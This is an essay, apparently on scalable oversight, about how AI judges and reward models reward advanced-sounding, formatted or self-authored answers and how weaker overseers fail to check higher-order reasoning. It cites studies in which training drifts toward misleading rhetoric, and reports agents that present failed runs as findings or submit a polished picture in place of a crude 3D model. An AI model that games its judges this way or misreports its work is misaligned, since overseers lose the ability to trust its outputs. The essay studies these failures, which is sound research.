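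Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". He argues that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, and that the more human abilities it surpasses, the harder it is to tell how capable it is.

Tests of cognitive development show the same unevenness. *Profiles of Mind* (2026) compares four chatbots with people on such tests. All four had perfect scores on language, and ChatGPT and Gemini beat university students in mathematics and causal reasoning. But all four did poorly on visual and spatial tasks, so an average across the tests would not accurately describe any of them.

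Unevenness can show up even within one kind of task. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. The example is dated, because models have since become much better at mathematics, but it illustrates the essay's point that one skill is a much poorer guide to similar skills in AI systems than in people, where it is often a good one.

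Like AI systems, people reason unevenly, but a person's average stage is usually close to the stages they use. This is not true of a model that outperforms students in one subject and fails at simple tasks in another, which is a strong reason not to assign a stage to an AI system as a whole.

An AI system's uneven performance is a reason to doubt that it has a single stage, but a much weaker reason to dismiss stage gaps. An overseer has to judge particular pieces of reasoning, and some of these can be above the overseer's stage even if the system does badly at other things. A system that misreads a simple diagram might still write a legal argument that its overseer mistakes for a simpler one. The quality of the system's moral language is almost no help in predicting this, so developers would have to test whether overseers understand the kind of argument they will judge.

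An AI system's uneven abilities also make some of an overseer's ordinary habits unreliable. When a human colleague makes a silly mistake, that is a reason to doubt the harder parts of their work, and a string of good answers is a reason to check less closely. But an AI system can make a silly mistake and still be right about the hard part, or give a string of good answers and then fail at something easy.

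## AI judges that favour advanced-sounding arguments

When AI models are trained, other AI models do much of the judging. Some developers use a large language model (LLM) as an "LLM judge" to compare or grade answers. Others use a reward model, which learns from people's verdicts and scores answers in their place. Like the children who liked arguments two stages above their own, either kind of judge can favour an answer without following its reasoning. Its verdicts may still be useful, depending on which features of the answers it favours and how the system responds.

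### What an approval is worth

A verdict is informative if the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones, whatever the reason. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (share of right answers approved ÷ share of wrong answers approved)

Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and a judge approves every answer that sounds advanced, which includes 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Approval then raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67 percent chance, even though the judge did not assess whether the answer was right.

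Then the system learns to make its wrong answers sound just as advanced. The judge now approves 80 percent of right and wrong answers alike, so its approval no longer helps to tell them apart. If the wrong answers come to sound better than the right ones, and the judge approves 90 percent of them, an approved answer has only a 47 percent chance of being right. The judge's approval lost its value because the answers changed, even though its preferences stayed the same, so a developer can't establish a judge's reliability once and depend on it from then on.

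### Why more judges do not cure a shared bias

Suppose 101 judges vote on which of two answers is right. Each has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

On average, about 61 judges choose correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. A panel of mediocre judges is therefore very accurate, because the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls two standard deviations below the average.

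Now suppose the wrong answer is the more impressive one and all the judges favour impressive answers, so each has only a 40 percent chance of choosing correctly. The same calculation gives the majority a 2 percent chance of being right, because voting amplifies the individual judges' tendency to be right or wrong.

Most sets of questions will contain some of each kind. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions, and 30 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, where the wrong answer sounds better. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall. But the panel gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it is right on 75 percent of the questions instead of 98 percent. Adding another thousand judges would not improve that result. The size of the majority would not reveal the mistakes either, because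 about 70 judges agree on the answer in both groups.

If one AI model is asked the same question 101 times, its answers are far from independent. Using a panel of models from different developers helps only with biases that the models don't share.

### How training turns a useful preference into a harmful one

A biased judge does more damage in training than in a single vote, because the system's answers change in response to the verdicts. A small invented example shows how. A system starts out producing answers in three styles, here counted per 1,000:

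- 500 plain answers, of which 200 are right
- 490 advanced-sounding answers, of which 343 are right
- 10 grandiose answers, of which 1 is right

The grandiose answers sound the most impressive because they don't have to fit the facts. The judge always prefers the more impressive of two answers and picks at random if they are in the same style. Each round of training doubles the ratio of advanced to plain answers and quadruples the ratio of grandiose to plain ones. The last column of the table shows how often the judge would pick the right answer when given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random.

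| Rounds of training | Plain | Advanced | Grandiose | Answers that are right | Judge picks the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 54% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 6% | 61% | 52% |
| 4 | 5% | 72% | 23% | 55% | 31% |
| 6 | 1% | 43% | 56% | 36% | 18% |

At the start, sophistication is a fair guide to correctness, and the training works for two rounds. By then the judge is hardly better than chance, because the system has stopped giving most of the plain-sounding wrong answers that the judge was good at rejecting. After that, the judge steers the system towards grandiose answers, and after ten rounds only 13 percent of the answers are right.

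In a comparison case, the judge makes random errors, approving 64 percent of right answers and 36 percent of wrong ones regardless of style. Training keeps only the answers it approves, and after six rounds, 97 percent of the answers are right.

The decline in the first case depends on the system being able to sound impressive in a way that does not make it more likely to be right. If 70 percent of the grandiose answers had been right, as with the advanced ones, the system would have levelled off at 70 percent and the judge would merely have stopped being useful. But the harmful style can be very rare at first, so a developer who tested the judge on a few dozen answers before training would probably not have seen any grandiose ones.

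*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while wrongly approving a bad one teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A judge that favours advanced-sounding arguments makes the second, more harmful error when a wrong argument sounds advanced.

This is why average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets a stricter condition: a model can be used to check claims only if there is a known limit on how often it passes false ones, whatever strategy the other system uses. The judge in the example has no such limit, because it rates any grandiose falsehood above a plain truth.

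Some of the same drift occurs in real training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its central term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. The paper reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback consistently increased all four kinds of bullshit the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

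In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it gave itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted or thought it deserved, without giving it any criteria. The 60 runs started from the same model and prompts but produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote hyphenated word salad, and another said its own draft was well structured and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case, because the judge changed along with the answers and nothing outside the model corrected either.

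### What AI judges reward besides correctness

Researchers test whether a judge responds to style by giving it pairs of answers that differ in style and as little as possible in content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model rewrote ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. In the example for jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

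Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The LLM judges picked the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but people mostly did too, and the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs.

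Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the human choices in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. This slight preference may be reasonable, since someone who knows the technical terms often knows the subject. But on the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features correlated with the reward models' choices at 0.36 and with people's choices at −0.12. The models seem to have learned to rely too heavily on a weak clue.

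The study compares AI judges with people's preferences, and people can also prefer the wrong answer. The rewriting changed more than style in at least one sentence, since the jargon version of the exercise sentence adds a mention of the breakdown of fat. The study is good evidence that AI judges favour technical and vague writing more than people do, but only indirect evidence that they choose it over correct answers.

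*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted and plain-prose versions of the same content. Four of five LLM judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average. With so few pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57 and 73 percent, but not the gap between 57 and 97 percent. The four judges came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a panel of them from all three companies would still have been biased.

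References can have a similar effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines authority bias as a tendency to score an answer higher because it mentions research, standards or experts, even when the references are irrelevant or invented. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM judges and people in a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

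An experiment with medical answers separates style from correctness most clearly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues took long medical answers that LLM judges had scored highly and attached them to unrelated questions. The answers kept their high scores, so the judges can't have been responding to whether they were right.

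The work being judged can also be polished but badly reasoned. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which candidates draft a ruling. The examining committee found the models' style and language exceptionally good, and one model's text almost indistinguishable from a professional's. But none of the rulings was consistent, logically sound and based on the right legal provisions. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a judge who doesn't understand the law would find it very hard to tell rulings like these from good ones.

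AI judges differ in which answers they favour. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges favoured longer answers and the fourth did not. It warns that choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

### Judges that favour their own work

To an AI judge, the most familiar way of writing is its own. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best one, so the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

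self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, including models whose answers were among the weakest. The effect remained when the grading criteria were removed, and telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced it. In simulated patient consultations, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 places.

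The judges' self-preference was stronger when they didn't know the models' names, so name recognition can't explain it. A preference for familiar wording could, and so could shared beliefs. For example, a model that is wrong about a drug will repeat the mistake in its answer and then approve of it when judging. Either explanation would be bad for oversight. The measure also misses any bias that all eight models share, because it compares them only with each other. If they all overrated long answers, their rankings would agree and measured self-preference would be zero.

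More capable judges aren't necessarily fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's quality and its bias towards itself. Some models could identify the better of two answers and still favoured their own. Grok 4 Fast picked the better answer 85 percent of the time and had almost no bias, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate but marked its own answers down. Self-preference may depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored stories and only slightly favoured those from their own character or model family.

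The research group Epoch AI found the same problem in comparisons with human work. It gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is more troubling than the medical result because the models rejected work that was better by a human standard. However, the tasks all come from one organisation, and the models' preference could reflect poor judgment of these tasks as much as bias.

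Epoch's report from the month before, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes flaws in AI work that such a judge might overlook. Claude Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a chart that it no longer communicated anything clearly, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the output limit set too low, so that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding. A judge that likes rich detail and striking results would probably prefer both to plainer, better versions.

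### The information left in a preference

An AI judge's preferences still have some use. The Dutch students in the sorting study put moral arguments in order up to about stage 4, so a judge with similar preferences would be good at removing crude arguments. Style is also some evidence of understanding, though it is weaker evidence in language models than in people, who mostly learn a field's vocabulary along with the subject.

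Some biases have also faded. Early LLM judges often favoured whichever answer came first or last, but *Judging the Judges* found that order had little effect on any of its five judges. Retraining can reduce other biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. The gap between how often the models and people chose exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. They still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5 percent of the pairs, down from 39.4 percent. The method also requires somebody to know in advance which features to exaggerate, and a system in training may find others.

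Calibrating a judge, or adjusting its scores until they match human verdicts, has a similar weakness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The developers adjusted the judge on four older models until it accepted about 3 percent of their work, as human evaluators did. They then used it on two newer models.

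| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores were at the right level for the older models but too high by a factor of two or three for the newer ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety thinks its judge fails because, like the systems it grades, it can't operate professional software reliably.

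Even so, the judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one could use it. But training depends on comparing answers to the same task, often from a single system, and a judge that ranks whole systems well can still choose the faked picture over an honest but plainer one.

### Separating recognition of quality from recognition of style

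Researchers can separate a judge's response to quality from its response to style by again writing each answer in both plain and lofty language, this time for questions with known answers. The judge then compares right and wrong answers in two sets of pairs, where the right answer is loftier in one set and plainer in the other.

Two judges could both be right 75 percent of the time overall. If one scores 75 percent whether the right answer sounds advanced or plain, its verdicts don't depend on style. If the other scores 95 percent when the right answer sounds advanced and 55 percent when it sounds plain, it is close to guessing in the second case. Selection during training produces more cases in which the wrong answer is the one that sounds advanced.

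Sentences that sound lofty but mean nothing make the test sharper, as the meaningless items do in the Defining Issues Test. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on 30 grammatical but empty sentences, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us". In an earlier study, 198 people had given these sentences an average rating of 2.56 on a five-point scale of profoundness. Herrera-Berg and colleagues report an average of 3.70 for the language models, with one exception. A version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback also rated every kind of statement as more profound than the version without this training did.

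In the same study, the models' ratings partly tracked people's ratings from statement to statement. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but giving it a few rated examples lowered its scores for nonsense to the human level without changing its scores for mundane and motivational statements.

The examples may have led GPT-4 to check whether the sentences meant anything, or it may only have learned to mark down sentences of that type. To find out, researchers should pair each piece of nonsense with a meaningful statement in the same style. For example, they could pair the claim that property laws bind people only because free people would consent to them with the nonsense sentence "Consent is the property by which free people bind the law to itself." A judge that has only learned to penalise lofty wording will mark both down, and one that favours such wording will mark both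 up.

Researchers testing current models need new items, because the published ones were probably in the models' training data. For longer answers, they could pair a good answer with the wrong question, as in the medical experiment, or change a few words so that a crucial step no longer follows.

Developers also need to repeat the test during training, using the system's latest answers. In the worked example, the judge would have passed at the start, when only 1 answer in 100 was grandiose. The best answers to check are the ones the judge scored highest, since training pushes the system towards those.

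## What a higher stage adds to the steps below it

A judge who ignores an argument's style can still try to check it one step at a time. This should work if higher-stage reasoning is only a long chain of lower-stage steps, but it may fail if the way the steps fit together adds something beyond the steps themselves.

### The Model of Hierarchical Complexity

Michael Commons's Model of Hierarchical Complexity gives an unusually exact account of how one stage differs from the next. It assigns a number, called an order, to a task rather than to a person, so it can describe one piece of an AI system's reasoning without placing the whole system at a stage. Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, set three conditions for an action to be one order above others:

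- Its definition refers to actions at the next lower order.
- It organises two or more of those actions.
- It organises them non-arbitrarily, meaning that the task does not work if someone combines them in just any way.

The model has 16 orders, numbered from 0. At order 0, a computer carries out fixed instructions on 0s and 1s. The highest orders involve creating and combining fields of knowledge. Theo Dawson's article for the Jean Piaget Society matches six of the orders in between with Kohlberg's moral stages.

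| Order | Example of what a person can do | Kohlberg's stage |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Primary | Add or multiply two numbers | 1 |
| 8. Concrete | Work out *a* × (*b* + *c*); judge a deal by what each side gets | 2 |
| 9. Abstract | Talk about traits, variables and "everyone in my group" | Between 2 and 3 |
| 10. Formal | Support a claim with logic and evidence | 3 |
| 11. Systematic | Relate several abstract ideas, such as promises, trust and relationships | 4 |
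| 12. Metasystematic | Find one principle behind several systems | 5 |

On this scale, Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3 are two orders apart, while his other neighbouring stages are only one apart.

Two rules determine the order of a combined action. Write *h*(*a*) for the order of action *a*, and *a* ∘ *b* for doing both *a* and *b*:

*h*(*a* ∘ *b*) = the larger of *h*(*a*) and *h*(*b*), if the sequence makes no difference to the outcome

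*h*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *h*(*a*) + 1, if *h*(*a*) = *h*(*b*) and the sequence does make a difference

Under the first rule, a task can get longer without reaching a higher order. Adding a hundred numbers takes more work than adding three, but it is the same kind of work. Under the second rule, the person also needs a rule that determines how the actions fit together.

### Checking the distributive law

Multiplication is repeated addition, so it meets the first of Commons's conditions. But 3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4, and it doesn't matter which 4 someone adds first, so multiplication is at the same order as addition. Working out 3 × (4 + 1) is one order higher because the sequence of steps matters. Adding before multiplying gives 15, while multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 1 gives 13.

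Another correct method is to multiply 3 by each number in the brackets and add the results. This always works because of the distributive law, *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac*.

Suppose a judge can add and multiply but hasn't learned the distributive law. The judge can check two methods of working out 3 × (4 + 1). The first method is to add 4 + 1 = 5, then multiply 3 × 5 = 15. The second is to multiply 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 1 = 3, then add 12 + 3 = 15. The judge can confirm that all five calculations are right, but they don't show why both methods give 15, or whether the methods would agree for other numbers.

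A picture shows why 3 × 5 = (3 × 4) + (3 × 1). In three rows of five dots, a vertical line after the fourth dot in each row divides the dots into 3 × 4 and 3 × 1 without changing how many there are. The same kind of picture works for any whole numbers.

Without this insight, a judge can approve a false rule. Suppose a system swaps the plus and times signs in the law and states that *a* + (*b* × *c*) = (*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*). Its example uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

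- 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56
- (0.5 + 0.3) × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Every calculation is correct again, but the rule is false. With 3, 4 and 1, one side is 7 and the other is 28. The two sides are equal only if *a* is 0 or the three numbers add up to 1, as they do in the system's example. A judge who checks only the calculations has as much reason to accept this rule as to accept the true one.

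### Two sound principles and a third

Moral arguments can have the same structure. The scoring manual by Commons and colleagues gives an example of metasystematic reasoning in which contracts and promises are both expressions of mutual trust. This principle can settle a conflict between two other principles, as an invented case shows.

Anna promises to keep a secret for her friend Ben, a bus driver. Ben then tells her that he has started having blackouts. One sound principle is that people should keep their promises, and another is that they should warn others of serious danger. A third principle decides between them:

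*Promises matter because people have to be able to rely on each other. Ben's passengers are relying on him to be fit to drive. He can't use Anna's promise to betray their trust, so she should report him if he won't report himself.*

A judge can agree that promises matter, that people should warn others of danger, and that the passengers are in danger. But these points alone don't settle what Anna should do. Someone could combine the same true statements with a different coordinating rule, such as that the earlier commitment always takes priority, and conclude that Anna should say nothing.

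The judge may also mistake the third principle for a simpler one, that preventing harm comes before keeping promises. Both principles lead to the same conclusion about the blackouts. But suppose Ben's secret is that he is about to join a rival company, which will cost his employer money. Anna should tell the employer according to the simpler principle, but the original one implies she should keep quiet, because Ben is free to leave and betrays nobody's trust by doing so.

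A judge at the lower stage can therefore check each part of an argument without having the rule that coordinates them. Writing the rule down as an extra step helps only if the judge understands it correctly and can tell whether it is a good rule.

### Using or testing a rule without understanding it

People often follow rules they don't understand. A pupil who has learned to work out the brackets first will get 3 × (4 + 1) right every time. According to the manual, someone who can only add can also reach the same answer, for example by adding 5 + 5 + 5.

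A judge can also test a rule without understanding it. The system's misleading example worked because the system chose the numbers, but the false arithmetic rule fails on any three positive whole numbers the judge tries. The distributive law always holds, and seeing it hold for a few sets of numbers the judge picked at random is good evidence for it.

These tests work because the judge can choose the cases and calculate both sides independently. The judge can test a sorting program in much the same way, by supplying a new list and checking whether it comes out in order.

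Testing is less useful in Anna's case. A judge may be certain about some moral cases and can reject any rule that approves of obvious cruelty. But a third principle matters most where the first two conflict, and there the judge has no independent answer to check it against. Passing the easy cases is weak evidence that the rule works in the hard ones. A judge who has misread the principle will also misread it in every test case, and so will test a different rule from the one in the argument.

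### When the lower-order version is too long

Someone can often avoid the higher-order rule in a particular case by doing more lower-order work. Adding fives is a practical way to work out 3 × (4 + 1), but 1,000 × (4 + 1) takes 999 additions. In Commons's model, an action organises at least two actions from the order below, so it contains at least four from two orders down and at least eight from three orders down. A patient judge could cope if the number only doubled with each order, but it can grow faster.

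Mathematical logic shows that the growth can be far greater. In first-order logic, a statement can generalise about individual things, such as numbers. Second-order logic can also generalise about sets of those things, third-order logic about sets of sets, and so on. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who noted in 1936 that moving up an order shortens infinitely many proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

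To state the result precisely, let *l* be the length of a theorem's shortest proof in arithmetic of one order, and *k* the length of its shortest proof in arithmetic of the order below. Choose any function *g* that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows. Then for infinitely many theorems,

*k* > *g*(*l*)

For example, if *g*(*l*) = 2ˡ, some theorem with a 100-line proof in the higher-order system needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ lines in the lower-order one. Gödel also pointed out that the higher-order system proves some statements that the lower-order system can't prove at all, so those proofs can't be rewritten in the lower-order system.

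In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete example. It is easiest to picture as a row of dominoes. The first domino falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. Therefore domino number *f*(5, 5) falls. Three rules define the function *f*:

- *f*(*n*, 1) = 2
- *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2
- *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))

The values start small:

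| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(1, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *f*(2, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| *f*(3, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *f*(4, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of twos means 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A stack of five twos equals a number with 19,729 digits. The domino in the conclusion, *f*(5, 5), is much further along than *f*(4, 4).

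The conclusion follows in first-order logic, but roughly speaking, a first-order proof has to count its way along the row. Boolos showed that in a standard system, any such proof has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols, so nobody could ever write it down. In second-order logic, he gave a proof that fits on a page or two. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its main idea:

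1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, it also contains the next one. Let *N* be the set of everything that belongs to every inductive set.
2. The number 5 is in *N*, because it is four steps from 1.
3. If *x* and *y* are in *N*, so is *f*(*x*, *y*). The proof shows this first for *x* = 1, and then shows that if it holds for one value of *x*, it holds for the next.
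4. Therefore *f*(5, 5) is in *N*.
5. The fallen dominoes form an inductive set, so they include everything in *N*, and *f*(5, 5) is one of them.

The proof never calculates *f*(5, 5). Most of the insight is in choosing definitions such as *N*. Once people had supplied one or two suitable definitions, a program could produce the rest of the proof by itself (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025).

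Boolos's question and its answer are both first-order, but the short proof connecting them is higher-order. Benzmüller and Kerber conclude in *A Lost Proof* that keeping a proof at the order of the original problem can make it unmanageably long. An overseer might similarly understand both the question and a system's answer but lack the concept that would make the argument short enough to check.

### Where the analogy with stages breaks

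People move between the orders of logic without noticing, and these orders are not developmental stages. Ketland's 2005 paper gives the example that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. People with no mathematical training find this obvious, but a first-order proof that doesn't refer to numbers or sets would probably take more than 100 million symbols. Boolos concluded from his own example that standard first-order systems are a poor model of how people recognise valid inferences.

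A higher-order proof is also easy to check. A program quickly verified all 14 steps of Ketland's version without any understanding of dominoes or sets. Someone limited to first-order logic lacks only an explicit principle about which sets exist, and can check the rest once they accept it. In a moral argument, however, the coordinating rule may be unstated, or may use familiar words that a lower-stage judge misreads.

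Gödel's result applies to infinitely many theorems, but not all, and nothing comparable is known about moral or legal arguments. The analogy shows only that an argument may be reducible to simpler steps in principle but impossible to check that way in practice. To find out how often this happens with ordinary arguments, researchers have to split some into steps and give the steps to weaker judges.

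### Whether the orders are real steps

A judge who checks only the calculations would miss the false arithmetic rule even if Commons's orders had nothing to do with human development. But the model can predict which arguments people will fail to follow only if its orders match real differences in difficulty.

Commons and his co-workers tested this in the 2014 study with 113 adults recruited online. Participants saw which combinations of ingredients, such as bleach or detergent, had removed a stain, then predicted the result of new combinations. The questions, about 100 in all, covered orders 7 to 11. Participants could see the answer directly at the lowest order, but at the highest they had to work out which two of four ingredients mattered and how those two worked together.

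The researchers used the answers to place all the questions on a single scale of difficulty, and questions from different orders did not overlap. The hardest question at one order was on average 0.66 points below the easiest at the next, while neighbouring questions within an order were 0.03 to 0.08 points apart. A question's order accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in difficulty.

This is strong evidence that the five kinds of question differ in difficulty, but weaker evidence that there are no levels of difficulty between them. Questions at order 9 involved two ingredients and those at order 10 involved four, so a question with three might have been of intermediate difficulty. Commons and colleagues can reply that length matters little. In earlier research on four kinds of problem, the number of calculations explained at most another 2.5 percent of the variation in performance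 once they had accounted for order.

The procedure may also have exaggerated the differences. Participants answered the questions from easiest to hardest, and the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. Anyone who gave up partway therefore failed all the harder questions without trying them. A better test would present the questions in random order and include some of intermediate length.

Dawson provides separate evidence from 378 moral interviews, in which scores for hierarchical complexity and for Kohlberg's stages correlated at 0.92 after a correction for measurement error. In another set of 637 interviews, the two scores were within half an order of each other 84 to 89 percent of the time at orders 10 to 12, but only 50 to 61 percent at orders 8 and 9. The two methods clearly measure something similar, but that could partly be education or vocabulary.

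The part of the scale that matters most for adult overseers is disputed. The psychologist Eeva Kallio questioned whether the systematic order is a separate step, and the Dare Association's *Research and Papers* lists a 1995 reply by Commons and others. According to a later reply on the website Integral World, some data from another critic, Helena Marchand, revealed stages beyond formal reasoning when researchers scored them for hierarchical complexity. But a scoring system that already includes those stages can't settle whether they exist. The stain experiment supports a step from formal to systematic reasoning, but it had no metasystematic questions, so it offers no evidence of a further step from Kohlberg's stage 4 to stage 5.

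The rule about sequence also works better for arithmetic than for morality. It gives a higher order to any task whose equally complex parts work only in one sequence, such as putting on socks and then shoes, whether or not the person has any insight. In Anna's case, the promise and the danger can be considered in either order, so a scorer has to decide from the wording whether a third principle organises the other two.

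A higher order also doesn't guarantee a better argument. Kallio (2020), in *From Multiperspective to Contextual Integrative Thinking in Adulthood*, points out that theories of ascending stages always involve a value judgement. Calling a higher-order argument an improvement requires such a judgement, even if counting how many times it organises simpler ideas may not. In arithmetic, only correct answers earn credit under the model. Moral arguments have no answer key, so an argument that reconciles two principles with a bad third principle could score as high as one with a good third principle.

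Other critics think the model leaves out part of adult development. In *Deconstructing Developmental Constructs* (Jordan and Murray, 2020), Thomas Jordan argues that people can handle very complex ideas without being able to observe their own thinking. Tom Murray adds that the model barely covers unlearning, or letting go of an old way of seeing things. An overseer may need both abilities to notice that they have replaced an unfamiliar argument with a familiar one. Jordan says that few studies have tested whether such abilities develop together with complexity of thinking, and that those studies are small and have methodological problems.

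## Splitting an argument into steps for a weaker judge

If a judge can't follow a whole argument, a developer can split it into parts that the judge can follow and collect a verdict on each. Several proposals for scalable oversight depend on such decomposition. It could help when the judge is at a lower developmental stage than the reasoner, as well as when the judge is short of time, provided that many small judgments combine into a sound judgment of the whole.

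### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult thinking as many small tasks, each done by someone who sees only that task. Iterated amplification uses this idea to train an AI system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate it with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. One person can't judge the designs well, and waiting to see how they work out would take ten years. Training proceeds in a loop:

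1. A person splits the question into subquestions, such as how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines the answers into an overall answer, which may involve value judgments, such as how much risk to accept.
4. The developer trains the system to give the overall answer directly.
5. The person uses copies of the improved system to tackle harder questions in the same way.

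At first the system's answers are useless and the person does all the work. The system then learns to copy the person's simplest answers. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes describes the next stage as a growing tree, in which each new model imitates a person who has help from the previous model. If all goes well, the final system approximates a huge team of people working on small parts of the question.

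Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the system has to find where an item ends up after dozens of moves. Forty moves are 20 moves followed by 20 more, so the question splits into two easier ones. The system learned all five problems almost as quickly as a system trained on the right answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split and combine questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems.

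The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the system can do better than one copy alone. This is a modest assumption for a single round, because the split only has to help a little. It becomes much stronger over many rounds, because repeated splitting must reduce every judgment that the final answer depends on to judgments that a person can make.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether this holds for AI safety research. One of its examples is how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about this subquestion even when they consider it on its own. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in this research.

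A stage gap affects steps 1 and 3 most. Even if the helpers answer every subquestion correctly, the person needs the coordinating rule to combine the answers. Without that rule, the person may not know which subquestions to ask.

### The arithmetic of 20 steps

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and a judge assesses each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the judge gets all 20 right is

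0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

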